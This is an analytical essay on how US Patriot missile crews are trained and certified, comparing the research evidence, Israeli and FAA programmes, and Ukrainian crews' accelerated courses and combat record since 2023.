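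Scenario writers have to vary more than the map and call signs, for example what causes an error, when it appears and which response is correct. Near misses would be a good source of material. Hawley and colleagues recommend learning from organisations such as air traffic control centres and nuclear submarine crews, which treat small lapses as warnings of larger failures.

### Evidence from experiments

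After the Vincennes accident, the US Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). According to Hawley and Mares, the Navy concluded from more than ten years of research that good decisions depended above all on situation awareness, which barely skilled operators could not achieve no matter how sophisticated their displays were. It also concluded that crews needed adaptive decision-making skills and that ships had to train teams as well as individuals.

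Hawley and Mares give these conclusions without effect sizes, so they don't show how much the training helped. The Army laboratory also took its scenario cycle and much of its advice on adaptive teams from a 1998 book that presented the Navy's research, so its agreement with the Navy is not independent confirmation.

Experiments on error management training provide firmer numbers. In this method, trainees receive basic information, work on difficult tasks with little guidance, and hear from the instructor that mistakes are useful. Keith and Frese's *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants in total. Each study compared the method with another, usually step-by-step instruction or exploration without encouragement to make errors.

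On average, trainees given error management training scored 0.44 standard deviations higher than the comparison group. The advantage was 0.80 on tasks that required new solutions but only 0.20 on tasks similar to those in training. If scores are normally distributed, the average trainee did better than about 79% of the comparison group on tasks that required new solutions and about 58% on the familiar ones. This pattern closely matches the distinction between adaptive and routine expertise.

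Error management training showed no significant advantage during training. *Self-regulatory processes in error management training* describes an experiment in which people trained to avoid errors did better during the sessions but worse on novel tasks afterwards. An instructor who judged the two methods by how smoothly the sessions went would have picked the one that prepared people less well for novel tasks. Patriot units that took satisfactory drills as proof of readiness could make the same mistake.

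Trainees who explore on their own seem to learn more when they are also encouraged to make errors. In *Integrating Errors into the Training Process*, Heimbeck, Frese and colleagues randomly assigned 87 people to three ways of learning a computer program. Those who explored and were told that errors were welcome did better than those who only explored or who followed step-by-step instructions. Across the studies that Keith and Frese combined, the advantage over exploration alone was small, with an effect size of 0.19.

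Most of this evidence comes from settings unlike a Patriot cabin. Of the 24 studies, 21 taught people to use software or search databases, and most used university students. In one study with a decision-making task, which is closer to a crew's job than word processing, the method did worse than telling people to avoid errors, by half a standard deviation. The method showed a clear benefit when trainees could easily see the effects of their actions and no significant benefit when they couldn't, although the difference between those two groups of studies was not statistically significant. A crew that holds fire on a doubtful track may never learn what it was, so the simulator and the instructor have to provide that information.

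A study of firefighters, which Keith and Frese describe but leave out of their average, comes a bit closer. Some trainees read accounts of fires in which the commander made mistakes, while others read success stories. Those who read about mistakes later identified more of the problems in new scenarios. Patriot crews could study shootdowns in the same way without repeating the errors themselves, though problems are easier to spot in a written case than at a console.

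In *Team Error Management Training*, Gray (2019) described his master's thesis as the first study to apply error management training to teams. A review by Ward and colleagues, summarised by the education group Whole School SEND, covered 140 publications on expertise and adaptation. Most of the experimental evidence concerned the transfer of knowledge to new tasks, and much less concerned adaptive skill itself. This evidence supports training for novelty in general, but it doesn't establish that such training would reduce fratricide.

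### Practice and rare errors

The laboratory regarded practice as the main factor in acquiring skill. But *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) found that deliberate practice accounted for 26% of the variation in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports and less than 1% in professions. It also accounted for less of the variation in less predictable activities, which is a problem for a programme meant to prepare crews for surprises.

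Anders Ericsson, the psychologist most associated with deliberate practice, objected that the analysis counted many activities that lacked a teacher or individual feedback. Whether training improves professionals is also a separate question from why some outperform others. If everyone in a profession has had similar training, it cannot explain much of the difference between them, even if it improved everyone's performance.

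Percentages of variation also make useful effects look small. *Effectiveness of Training in Organizations* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 2003) found that workplace training improved behaviour by an average of 0.62 standard deviations, which corresponds to only about 9% of the variation. Still, less than 1% of the variation would correspond to an effect below about 0.2 standard deviations, so the conversion only partly answers the objection. The laboratory had better support for the kind of practice it recommended than for the claim that more hours would produce experts, and the second claim matters when the Army decides how long to train a crew.

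Another objection is that crews may be unable to develop reliable intuition about false tracks. Kahneman and Klein argued in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that intuition deserves trust only when the environment contains regular cues and people have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. Klein developed the recognition-primed model on which the laboratory relied, so one of the laboratory's main sources accepts this limit.

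Dangerous misclassifications in war don't meet those conditions. A crew may serve for years without seeing one, and the feedback may come only after someone has died. An experienced officer who says that a track "feels wrong" may have no more insight than a new officer.

Simulators can present more false tracks in a week than an officer would meet in a career, and reveal immediately that they were false. Kahneman and Klein also accept that an uncertain environment can contain valid cues, and name warfare as an example. But trainees will only learn the cues that the designers put in. If phantom tracks flicker in the simulator but not in the field, practice will make crews confident in a cue that misleads them. Repeated exposure to errors may also change how much crews trust the system overall, which is a separate training problem.

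The most convincing reply is that adaptive expertise doesn't have to be intuitive. The second crew in the example knew that phantom tracks occur, secured its launchers against an automatic shot and looked for independent evidence, none of which required intuition. A crew can learn to reason this way from relatively few cases, although it still has to recognise when to do so.

### The case for drill

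Hawley and Mares wrote that crew drills are suitable for some air defence jobs but not for training people to fight the air battle. The second claim is probably too strong, because the crew that fired at the Tornado had about a minute at most, and no one can work out a classifier's logic in that time while also trying to remember which button queries a track.

Rosen, Coffman and colleagues (2017), in *Naturalistic Decision-Making in Emergency Medical Services*, make a similar case for paramedics. When a procedure such as injecting medication becomes automatic, the paramedic does it faster and more accurately and has more attention left for the patient. Hatano and Inagaki thought people often begin to ask why a skill works once practice has freed them from watching every step. In a 2025 study by Mancenido and colleagues, cited in *Under the hood of Adaptive Expertise*, rehearsing a teaching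 technique appeared to help teachers adapt it.

Hawley and Mares don't reject this. Their programme starts with routine expertise and adds surprises only after crews have mastered the basics. Ivy (2023) surveys research on skill and also argues that automatic and deliberate control can work together. The practical disagreement is about what to drill and when to stop drilling.

ARI, the Army's research institute for the behavioural and social sciences, worked with Army schools on programmes such as Think Like a Commander, which used drill to try to make ways of thinking automatic, rather than fixed responses. For a Patriot crew, that could mean asking the same two questions about every track, in scenarios where the answers differ: what else might have produced it, and who else could confirm it?

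A simple drill might have saved the F/A-18, if Hawley's account is right. A crew that always checked the battery's mode before readying a launcher would have caught the danger without needing to understand phantom tracks. But someone has to see the danger before writing the drill, and the commanders who had put the launchers on standby apparently hadn't seen it.

Crews can also do much of the thinking before the minute in which they must decide whether to fire. At the start of a shift, they can establish which friendly radars might interfere with theirs, which aircraft are due home and by what route, and what mode the battery is in. They can then drill the checks that use this information until they can finish them before a launch.

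## Training time, crew turnover and certification in Patriot units

Crews need practice before they can finish those checks in time, and in 2006 the US Army gave them comparatively little. A new officer could be running Patriot engagements about eight months after starting to learn the system. Hawley and colleagues found that two similar jobs, Israeli Patriot officer and American air traffic controller, each took more than two years to prepare for. A longer course does little good, however, if people leave the job soon after finishing it.

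### Preparation times in 2006

The American Patriot figures are estimates from people who knew the system. All the totals run from the start of training to full qualification.

| Job | Courses | Time in the unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 4 months | At least 4 months | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | 19 weeks | At least 4 months | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | 15 months | At least 16 months | At least 31 months |
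| US en-route air traffic controller | 4 months | 2 to 3 years | 28 to 40 months |

An Israeli officer started as an enlisted assistant. After a four-month course, trainees spent four months to a year observing in the control station and doing other battery work, then trained for two more months to become full assistants. The Israelis picked their officer candidates from the best sergeants. These candidates did seven months of officer training and spent another year in the unit, practising on simulators. They then had to complete a final two-month tactics course before they could join a three-officer crew that answered real alerts.

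The 31-month figure slightly overstates the difference because it includes a three-month basic officer course that probably had little to do with Patriot. The gap was much smaller for enlisted operators. An Israeli assistant took 10 to 18 months to qualify fully, compared with about nine months in the US Army. However, maintenance took up more than half of the American course, which left less than ten weeks to learn to fight the air battle. The Israelis trained their operators only for the air battle.

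Israeli and American crews differed most in their officers' experience. An Israeli officer had done the assistant's job before becoming responsible for identifying tracks, while an American officer could arrive knowing nothing about Patriot and have that responsibility eight months later.

En-route controllers guide aircraft between airports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested applicants' aptitude before admitting them to its academy. Each student there worked with about two instructors, one to coach and one to check individual skills. Graduates then spent two to three years as apprentices. They could work alone only after they passed performance tests and a mentor judged them ready. A controller who moved to another centre had to start the apprenticeship again, presumably because the traffic there was different.

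But an air traffic controller directs real aircraft on every shift and soon finds out if a decision was wrong. A Patriot crew on alert mostly watches a quiet screen, so two more years on alert would add many hours but few decisions. The Israelis partly solved this by building their unit training around simulators.

Hawley and colleagues also cite two estimates of how much practice it takes to become an expert, neither of which comes from research on missile crews. Donald Norman estimated that it takes at least 5,000 hours to become an entry-level expert in any complex activity, and Anders Ericsson and Neil Charness estimated that it takes 10,000 hours to go from novice to expert. Hawley and colleagues admit that the answer depends on how one defines an expert.

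Hawley and Mares nevertheless treat the lower figure of 5,000 hours as an unavoidable requirement, and say that the Israeli and FAA programmes are consistent with it. That reading is generous, because 31 months at 40 hours a week is only about 5,400 hours. An Israeli officer would have to practise for nearly every working hour to reach 5,000, and some of that time went on other duties. The estimates suggest that eight months, or about 1,400 working hours, is too short, but they don't show whether the right figure for the Army is 15 months or 30.

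The Army has since changed the content of its training, but there is less evidence that it has made the training longer. Hawley found in 2017 that it had not substantially lengthened its courses. In Air Defense Artillery Journal (2020), David Shank, then acting commandant of the Air Defense Artillery School, described a new five-day field exercise and an assessment of lieutenants that would continue throughout their careers. The exercise was mainly about leadership and general soldiering, so it probably did little to prepare crews to judge a doubtful radar track.

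### The gunnery tables

Once soldiers reach a battalion, they work through the gunnery tables, which are groups of tasks in rising order of difficulty. Hawley and Mares describe the programme of the 5th Battalion, 7th Air Defense Artillery Regiment (5-7 ADA), in which deadlines were counted from the day a soldier arrived.

Tables I to IV covered individual skills, and soldiers had 90 days to complete them. They learned to set up and maintain the equipment, then what the switches and symbols meant, then the basics of the air battle. To pass Table IV, they had to fight a simple simulated battle, service a five-ton truck and hold a licence to drive their equipment. Trainers in the units generally thought that new soldiers and officers fell short of the Table IV standard, which soldiers were supposed to have met by the end of their initial course.

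In Tables V to VIII, individuals learned to work as a crew within 180 days of arrival. Crews fought harder simulated battles and practised moving the battery. In Table VIII they were then tested on seven tasks: air defence against hostile aircraft, air defence against ballistic missiles, scouting a new position, packing up the battery, setting it up again, reloading missiles and running a command post.

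Tables IX to XII, due within 270 days, repeated the pattern with a night move and more intense air battles. Table XII had the same seven tasks as Table VIII. The battalion warned in its documents that air battle skills are "highly perishable," and soldiers continued sustainment training for the rest of their time in the unit, with refresher sessions, reading and tactical seminars.

The programme includes a sample progress form with dates from 1994, so the Army was probably using some version of this system nine years before the shootdowns. On the form, a sergeant passes Table XII about six weeks after Table VIII.

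### Why Table VIII was a "learner's permit"

The Army laboratory's interviewees often described Table VIII, the entry standard for Patriot crews, as a learner's permit. A crew that passed it could handle straightforward situations but might struggle when appearances were misleading. According to Hawley and Mares, Table VIII was the "limited standard" that the Army board had criticised after the shootdowns. If so, a crew could have met the standard and still been unready for the decision about the Tornado.

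Part of the problem is that task standards are best suited to procedures with a fixed order, such as reloading a missile, where an evaluator can time the steps and count the mistakes. In an air battle, the crew's next step should depend on what has just appeared, and quite different sequences can end equally well. A crew could therefore pass every task and still, as Hawley and colleagues warned, not know how to fight the battle.

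Each certification in 5-7 ADA included a simulated battle at a set level as well as task standards. The levels rose from low to high intensity, but a more intense battle isn't necessarily more confusing. The battalion's task list covers hostile aircraft and ballistic missiles but has no separate task for recognising a friendly aircraft or a false track, though the scenarios may have contained both.

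Hawley and Mares thought the programme's structure was excellent, but they warned mainly that commanders should not assume a certified crew was qualified. They accepted that units may need certification deadlines to report their readiness. These deadlines also give a commander a reason to pass a weak crew, and Hawley and Mares warned units against judging crews with "rubber rulers."

### How units lose experience

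The Patriot battalion 5-7 ADA certified soldiers in designated crews, so when one member left, the others had to learn to work with a replacement. Promotion also takes officers away from the console, and may do so just as they are becoming good at the job. Hawley and colleagues wanted the Army to develop Patriot operators much as it develops aviation warrant officers, technical specialists who keep flying throughout their careers while other officers eventually become staff officers and commanders.

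Moving people between units also has a benefit. Lieutenant Morgan Lloyd wrote in Air Defense Artillery Journal (2021) that soldiers who served in South Korea took valuable experience to their next posts, which enriched the whole force. But the battalion they leave still has to train replacements.

Deployments take time from training, though they should also build experience, and combat certainly can. Sergeant First Class Daniel Johnson, who evaluated crews for a battalion spread across Kuwait, wrote in the same 2021 issue that Patriot units were so busy they seldom taught basic gunnery tasks. His battalion ran classes for promising junior soldiers, between shifts when necessary. Their final exercise was to plan how their batteries would get from the end of a deployment to Table VIII in eight months. If eight months was realistic, a battalion that alternated nine-month deployments with nine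 months at home would have about a month left for anything more advanced.

A crisis can make training problems worse. As tension with Iran rose between May 2019 and February 2020, the Army more than tripled its air defence presence in the Middle East. The deployments used more than half of the air defence forces available to the command that supplies Army units from the United States. Major General Clement Coward, who led the effort, and Major Joshua Urness wrote in the 2020 Air Defense Artillery Journal that their headquarters accepted more risk in overseeing training to reduce risk in the Middle East. That was a reasonable choice in an emergency, but it left the next crews to deploy with less support.

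Hawley and Mares suggest that training in coordination, such as how to communicate and share work, might partly make up for turnover in Patriot crews, provided that each member is already well trained. An Army study of attack helicopter crews found that such training produced results equal to keeping the same people together. The approach would still need testing in a Patriot cabin.

### Periodic examinations in Israel

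After qualifying, Israeli operators took regular hands-on examinations, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically. Hawley and Mares describe no such rule at 5-7 ADA, where crews maintained their skills through refresher training and study.

The automatic suspension matters because it takes the decision away from a commander who may be short of crews. It also removes people whose skills have faded since they qualified, which a deadline for a first certificate cannot do. But the rule is harder to apply when no replacement is nearby. If an American officer were suspended months into a deployment, the commander might have to choose between a tired crew and an unqualified one. Examiners who knew that would be under pressure to pass people, so the examinations would probably need outside evaluators.

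### Master gunners

Patriot master gunners are sergeants who plan crew training and judge whether crews meet the standard. They train for the role in a ten-week course. Instructors cited in the 2021 Air Defense Artillery Journal say about 65% of students have historically passed, so a unit may give up a sergeant for ten weeks without gaining a master gunner.

The pass rate is low partly because some students know little when they arrive, though the course may also be strict. Johnson wrote that candidates typically got one or two weeks of preparation, which was often their first contact with parts of the system outside their own job. His classes for junior soldiers were meant to start that preparation earlier.

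A good master gunner can be the coach that crews often lacked, but how much that coaching helps with doubtful tracks depends on what the master gunner has learned to look for. Students finish the course by presenting an air defence plan to a panel of experts, which tests planning more directly than judgement during an engagement.

### A stretched force in 2025

In July 2025 General James Mingus, the Army's vice chief of staff, called Patriot the Army's "most stressed force element." Trevithick (2025) reported in *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter* that the Army had 15 Patriot battalions, plus two that only train. One of the 15 was undergoing a major overhaul, which left 14 available. One battalion had been in the Middle East for close to 500 days, almost twice the usual nine months, although its soldiers may not all have stayed that long.

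Riki Ellison, who chairs the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, gave a bleaker account in the group's *Virtual CRT*. He said that only six or seven battalions were operating at a time, because the others had to rest and recover, and he thought most of those deployed were short of people. Ellison was arguing for more resources and gave no official source. His count doesn't contradict Mingus's, since a battalion can be counted as available while it recovers from a deployment.

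The Army planned to add four battalions, including one for Guam, to the existing 15, an increase of 27%. Mingus gave no dates. A battalion typically has three to five batteries, so the new battalions would have roughly 12 to 20 control stations to staff. More battalions should eventually allow longer periods at home. At first, though, the new units will probably take experienced officers and master gunners from the old ones, leaving both old and new units with more beginners.

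New equipment will require more training. Mingus expected a new radar and command network to make 15 battalions equivalent to about 30, partly because units could spread out in smaller groups. The network replaces Patriot's existing command posts, so even experienced crews will have to learn a new system. If units spread out, the Army will also need good supervisors in more places, unless the network lets them supervise remotely. All these plans predate the 2026 war with Iran.

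### The Army's case for short courses

The Army has a limited number of soldiers from which to form deployable crews. Mingus said it had cut air defence to help pay for more ground combat brigades after 2001. Jamie Jarrard, a retired lieutenant general on the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance panel, thought Army recruiting was going well overall but wondered whether individual specialities would get enough people.

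Longer training would make that shortage worse. Suppose an officer spends three years in the Patriot force, including training. Eight months of training leaves 28 months of qualified service, while 31 months leaves five. To keep the same number of qualified officers, the Army would have to train more than five times as many or keep each one much longer. A career track like the one for Army pilots would therefore make long training far easier to justify.

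It is also unclear how much engagements would improve if courses were longer. Hawley and colleagues compared how long each organisation trained people, but not how well those people then performed, and they did not claim that either the Israelis or the FAA had the right answer. The Israelis and the FAA also chose trainees carefully, so any better results might owe as much to selection as to training time. The Army later trained Ukrainian Patriot crews in about ten weeks, though under very different conditions.

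The Pentagon's repeated finding that Patriot training was inadequate doesn't show that the courses were too short either, because a long course can also prepare people badly. The FAA noticed that trainees who had spent time at a control centre before their formal training progressed faster and dropped out less. That is evidence for letting people watch the job first, although the trainees who had done so may also have been keener. It would cost the Army less than doubling the length of a course.

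Hawley and colleagues called for experiments on training time. The Army could test crews with different amounts of training on the same unfamiliar scenarios, including some in which the system mislabels friendly aircraft as missiles. It could then count each crew's mistaken shots and missed threats.

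## Ukrainian Patriot crews since 2023

The war in Ukraine has become a rough test of how long Patriot crews need to train. In January 2023 the US Army began a ten-week course teaching Ukrainian soldiers to operate and maintain a Patriot battery. By early May Ukrainian crews were firing at Russian missiles near Kyiv.

### The first course

The Ukrainians trained at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma where about 5,000 American and foreign students take Patriot courses each year. Their commanders had picked them for their air defence experience, and many knew the S-300, a Soviet-designed long-range missile system. Carberry, in *Ukrainians a ‘Quick Study’ on Patriot System; U.S. Army Taking Notes*, reports a class of 65 with about 20 American instructors and nearly as many interpreters. The Army had started with two interpreters. Within days the instructors realised they needed more for the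 technical vocabulary, and 18 language specialists came from around the Army, according to *US Military Offers First Glimpse of Training for Ukrainian Troops in America* (2023).

Some reports put the class at about 100 soldiers, a number that probably comes from the Pentagon's original plan. *Ukrainian Troops Headed to U.S. for Patriot Missile Training* (Lopez) gave the plan as 90 to 100 soldiers. *Ukraine conflict* (Roaten) still gave "about 100" in March, when journalists who visited Fort Sill were reporting 65. For that course, 65 is the better figure, though some of the other soldiers in the plan may have trained in Europe.

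In the ten-week course, Ukrainian crews trained from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., six days a week, according to Bertrand and Graef in *Ukrainian troops impress US trainers as they rapidly get up to speed*. Assuming ten hours of training a day, the course came to about 600 hours, or 15 ordinary working weeks. That is nearly as much course time as American Patriot officers had in 2006. But the Americans then spent at least four months in a unit before they qualified, while the Ukrainians had two more weeks of training before they took the system to war.

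The instructors also taught four courses at once, for operators, launcher crews and two kinds of maintainer. Each course normally takes 8 to 24 weeks. The instructors split the 24-week maintenance course between two groups, one learning the radar and the other the launcher and control station. No one had to master the whole system in ten weeks, and only some of the 65 trainees learned to run an air battle.

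The pace of training depended on how quickly the trainees became proficient. They already understood radar and layered defence, so instructors skipped introductory lectures and cut some lessons from days to hours. Durova reports in *Our soldiers deploy a Patriot battery in 40-45 minutes* that the class finished the standard material early and spent the remaining time practising.

The trainees also began writing their own scenarios, based on what they had recently seen Russian forces do. "They in effect took over part of their training," an official at Fort Sill told Carberry. This partly solved the problem of stale scenarios. But people who write scenarios from their own experience will mostly write about threats they have met, so the trainees might never have included a friendly aircraft mislabeled as a missile.

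From 1 to 14 April, the 10th Army Air and Missile Defense Command tested the trainees at Drawsko Pomorskie in Poland, on the equipment they would take home. It also taught them where to place a battery to protect the most important sites. Before the trainees left Oklahoma, Defense News had reported that they would go to Germany.

### German training and later crews

A second group trained in Germany while the first was at Fort Sill. Germany and the Netherlands were jointly supplying another battery, and the groups were to meet in Europe to check that their systems worked together. Militarnyi's *The Ukrainian military is completing its training on the Patriot SAM systems* reports that the instructors in Germany thought highly of the trainees' preparation and motivation, which is encouraging but isn't a test result.

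Training in Germany continued as Ukraine received more batteries. A photograph in TWZ's *Ukraine’s Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* shows Ukrainian and German soldiers with Patriot systems at a German training area in June 2024. Euromaidan Press' *TWZ* lists seven batteries that Ukraine had received by August 2025: three from the United States, two from Germany, one from Romania and the joint German-Dutch one.

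Sixty-five people can't run seven batteries around the clock, so crews who never attended the Fort Sill course must account for much of Ukraine's later combat record. If those crews started with less experience than the first class, comparing the two groups would reveal far more about short training than the first class's record alone.

### What the Pentagon's inspector general checked

The DoD Office of Inspector General concluded in its *Audit of DoD Training of Ukrainian Armed Forces* (2024) that the course had made the Ukrainians proficient in operating and maintaining Patriot. The auditors found no gap in the instruction and made no recommendations about it. They redacted the number of trainees in the published version.

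The auditors visited Fort Sill once, in February 2023, about halfway through the course. They watched lessons, reviewed the curriculum and interviewed two Ukrainian officers. To assess the trainees' performance, they relied on the judgement and reports of the units that had trained them, and on a checklist from Poland that included moving the battery's power plant. Instructors found and fixed weaknesses such as rough handling of a fibre-optic cable.

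Some training came closer to the supervisor's job. At one simulator, trainees practised identifying hostile targets, shooting them down and working out where the wreckage might land. But the auditors report no scores for these exercises and don't mention any in which the computer was wrong about a target.

Both Ukrainian officers said they would have liked more time on the real system with live fire. The command that ran the Polish event wrote afterwards that a longer stay would have allowed training with live rounds and live aircraft. Live aircraft would have been especially useful for teaching crews to recognise friendly aircraft.

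The finding also seems to conflict with those of the Pentagon's own test office, which had repeatedly found American Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements. They could both be right, because the test office watched how crews coped in operational tests, while the auditors asked whether the Army had taught the trainees to use the equipment. A crew could satisfy the auditors and still have only something like the "learner's permit" to which Army interviewees compared Table VIII.

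The maintenance finding also has limits. According to The Defense Post, a separate inspector general's report found that the Pentagon had not given Ukrainian Patriot personnel advanced training in life-cycle maintenance. That training covers anticipating what a system will need to keep running, which is a different skill from repairing a current fault.

### Missiles, aircraft and a lost F-16

The first success came about three weeks after the Polish event. Mykola Oleshchuk, then commander of Ukraine's Air Force, announced that a Patriot had shot down a Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile, on 4 May 2023. The Pentagon confirmed it a few days later. Ukraine then claimed to have shot down six Kinzhals in a single attack on 16 May. Russia claimed to have destroyed a Patriot that night, while American officials said the system was damaged but still worked.

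Defense One (2024) reported that Ukrainian Patriot batteries had shot down all of the more than 30 ballistic missiles that Russia fired at Kyiv in the summer of 2023. The crews had finished an accelerated course only months earlier, so the short training had clearly left them able to use the weapon.

Ukrainian crews also used Patriot against Russian aircraft. The Ukrainian Air Force said Patriot had shot down several planes and helicopters over Russia's Bryansk region on 13 May 2023. The American colonel Rosanna Clemente later said that a Patriot ambush had brought down an A-50 radar aircraft in January 2024. An ambush takes skill and nerve, because the crew has to move a large, conspicuous system close to the front, fire and get away. But a crew that sets out to shoot down a particular Russian aircraft has less reason to doubt that its target is Russian.

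The F-16 that Ukraine lost on 26 August 2024 bears more directly on fratricide. It crashed during a large Russian missile and drone attack, killing its pilot, Oleksiy Mes. The Ukrainian military said it lost contact with him as he approached another target. Mariana Bezuhla, a member of parliament, claimed that a Patriot had shot the jet down because units failed to coordinate. Oleshchuk accused her of discrediting the armed forces. President Zelensky dismissed Oleshchuk that week without linking the decision to the crash.

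The loss is established, but Bezuhla published no evidence that settles whether friendly fire caused it. Her claim is plausible because a fighter chasing missiles flies close to the targets a Patriot crew is trying to shoot down. Even if she was right, one case couldn't show whether Ukrainian crews make this mistake more or less often than American ones. That comparison would require knowing how many friendly flights passed within range of a battery. Ukraine also flies many of the same Soviet-designed aircraft as Russia, which makes identification harder than it was for the coalition in 2003.

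### The fall in interception rates in 2025

Ukraine's reported interception rate for ballistic missiles fell from 37% in August 2025 to 6% in September, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia modified its missiles to evade Ukrainian air defence* (2025). Firstpost reported that the Centre for Information Resilience had compiled the figures from Ukrainian Air Force data. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, used different sources and put the August rate at about 44%.

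*Iskander*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives figures for Russia's main ballistic missiles over a longer period. The first row covers the Iskander and the Kinzhal. The 2025 rows cover the Iskander and, until the end of September, the similar KN-23.

| Period | Fired | Intercepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to 24 October 2025 | 939 | 227 | 24% |
| Start of 2025 to the summer | 128 | 20 | 16% |
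| June to September 2025 | 179 | 67 | 37% |
| 1 to 24 October 2025 | 78 | 14 | 18% |

On these figures, the summer of 2025 was unusually good, and October was about as bad as the spring. The first row includes months before Ukraine had any Patriot batteries, so 24% is not a Patriot success rate.

Interception rates varied widely around the averages. From June to September, Ukraine intercepted nothing in 36 of 50 attacks, and 52 of its 67 interceptions came in six engagements. In one of those, it shot down all eight missiles. This variation fits better with large differences in conditions, such as whether a battery was anywhere near the target, than with interceptions depending mainly on a steady level of crew skill.

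Many targets had no Patriot protection. The Missile Matters newsletter analysis *What Happened to Ukraine's Ballistic Missile Defense?* notes that Russia was firing more ballistic missiles at places near the front, where Ukraine had few systems that could stop them. Those missiles lower the national interception rate, even though no Patriot crew had a chance to fire at them.

RUSI did find a decline around cities that had Patriot batteries. The best-known explanation is that Russia changed how its missiles fly. The US Defense Intelligence Agency, quoted by TWZ, blamed improvements that let missiles manoeuvre and change their trajectory. RUSI thought a steeper and faster descent was plausible, because it leaves less time to intercept the missile and lets it turn more sharply. It also thought better decoys were plausible, but had no concrete evidence for them. It was less convinced that Russia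 was overwhelming the defences with large salvos, since Ukraine seemed to do better against bigger attacks.

Ukraine was also short of interceptors. Missile Matters says that crews at first often fired two or three at each missile and later probably fired only one. It puts the reported success rate of a single PAC-3 MSE, the newest Patriot interceptor, at 60 to 70% before the decline. If shots succeed or fail independently, firing two raises the chance of a hit to 84 to 91%. The real gain is probably smaller, because a missile that can out-turn one interceptor may well out-turn the next. Still, rationing shots would noticeably worsen a crew's results even if its skill stayed the same. Missile Matters acknowledges that the shortage can't easily explain a sudden fall in September, because it already existed in August.

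The shortage got worse in 2026. NV's *U.S. forces adopting Ukraine’s tactics for Patriot systems* reported in March that Ukraine had received about 600 Patriot missiles in total, while countries in the Middle East had used more than 800 in the first days of the war with Iran. Ukraine had probably faced more ballistic missiles than it had received Patriot interceptors. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army’s Air Defense Focus Shifts* cites a Center for Strategic and International Studies estimate that the American stockpile had fallen from 2,330 to around 800 by late July. A poor interception rate in 2026 could therefore simply mean that crews had few interceptors left to fire.

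### Why interception rates can't isolate crew skill

In October 2025, Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian Air Force's head of public communications, said that Patriot "operates in automatic mode when engaging ballistic missiles" (Tyshchenko, 2025, *Ukraine's Air Force explains why Patriot systems have become less effective*). This matters more for training than any of the percentages above. If he meant the Patriot setting of that name, the crew makes few of the decisions that determine whether an interceptor hits. The crew still has to place the battery well, keep it working, and choose its settings and how to use its missiles, but the interception itself depends mainly on the radar, the software and the interceptor.

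This applies to the successes of 2023 as well as the failures of 2025. Crediting short training for the successes while blaming Russian engineering for the failures would be inconsistent. The crews presumably had more experience in 2025, but their results were worse.

An interception rate also leaves out the cases that most clearly show a supervisor's judgement. It counts only intercepted and missed missiles, so it doesn't include cases where a crew correctly holds fire on a friendly aircraft or shoots at a false track.

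Missile Matters asks for the number of attempted interceptions, which Ukraine doesn't publish. That would at least remove the missiles that no battery tried to stop. To judge the crews, analysts would also need to know, for each engagement:

- which mode the battery was in, and how many interceptors of which type it fired
- how the computer classified the track, and what the object turned out to be
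- whether the crew questioned or overrode the system, and whether it was right
- which friendly aircraft were in range and how their IFF was working.

Ukraine has obvious reasons to keep most of this secret during a war. Simulator tests would be easier to share with allies and could include misclassified friendly aircraft, which will rarely appear in combat data.

### What made ten weeks enough

The Fort Sill class had several advantages over ordinary American students, of which the most important was probably prior knowledge. A senior official said the trainees could move on to advanced scenarios that normally take 30 weeks of study because they already understood radar theory and the physics of an engagement. The ten weeks were largely a conversion course for soldiers who had spent years learning another air defence system.

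Their experience with less automated systems may also have helped. An official told Carberry that Patriot gives far more help in deciding when and how to engage than the systems the Ukrainians were used to, where they had to do more of the calculations and make more of the decisions themselves. Hawley and colleagues had left open whether Patriot trainees should start on less automated equipment, as these trainees had in effect done. That experience might make them better at noticing when the computer's answer looks wrong, but it might also make them too ready to rely on the computer. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

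The effects of selection are hard to separate from those of experience. Several trainees had more than one degree, and many had been engineers before the war. General Christopher Cavoli, who then commanded US forces in Europe, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in April 2025 that he had been "a little bit dubious" at first, and that Ukraine had put its "best people" on Patriot. An army can do that for its first 65 trainees, but it gets harder with each new battery because the best candidates are already serving in control stations.

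The trainees were also unusually motivated, because they were learning to defend their own cities and some had already lost family members. Several worked 60-hour weeks and asked for more practice. An ordinary peacetime class might not learn as much from the same timetable.

Bertrand and Graef report that the Ukrainian battalion commander had carried out several real interceptions before reaching Fort Sill, while his American counterpart had carried out none. After the course, Ukrainian crews went home to frequent attacks and learned from combat, where they could usually find out quickly whether a missile had got through. They learn much less from that feedback about rare errors, such as misclassifying a friendly aircraft.

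Ukrainian tactics differed from American ones, as the ambushes of Russian aircraft show. If a battery moves often and fires from unexpected places, its good results may come more from those tactics than from the course. A different interceptor or a software update could also change the results, even with the same crew. Ukraine has used both the PAC-3, which destroys a missile by hitting it directly, and the older PAC-2 GEM-T, which RUSI thinks may be less effective against targets that manoeuvre sharply.

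The same small group had all these advantages, so the first course can't show how much each contributed. A fair comparison would put S-300 veterans and newcomers through the same ten-week course, then test both groups on unfamiliar scenarios with some misclassified tracks. If the newcomers did nearly as well as the veterans, the case for shorter courses would be strong.

### The 25-minute claim

People who argue that Ukrainian crews outperformed American ones often mention how fast the Ukrainians could set up a battery. The claim comes from an American instructor at Fort Sill, whom Voice of America quoted without naming. He said that US soldiers take 40 to 45 minutes and that "Ukrainians manage it in 25."

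Other accounts from the same visit are less dramatic. With reporters watching, the trainees took 45 minutes, which a trainer called good. The press report *‘Absolutely a Quick Study’* says they could do it in under 45 minutes, which it gives as the Army's standard. It also says they practised the whole sequence two or three times a day. The instructor may have meant their best run, or started timing at a different step.

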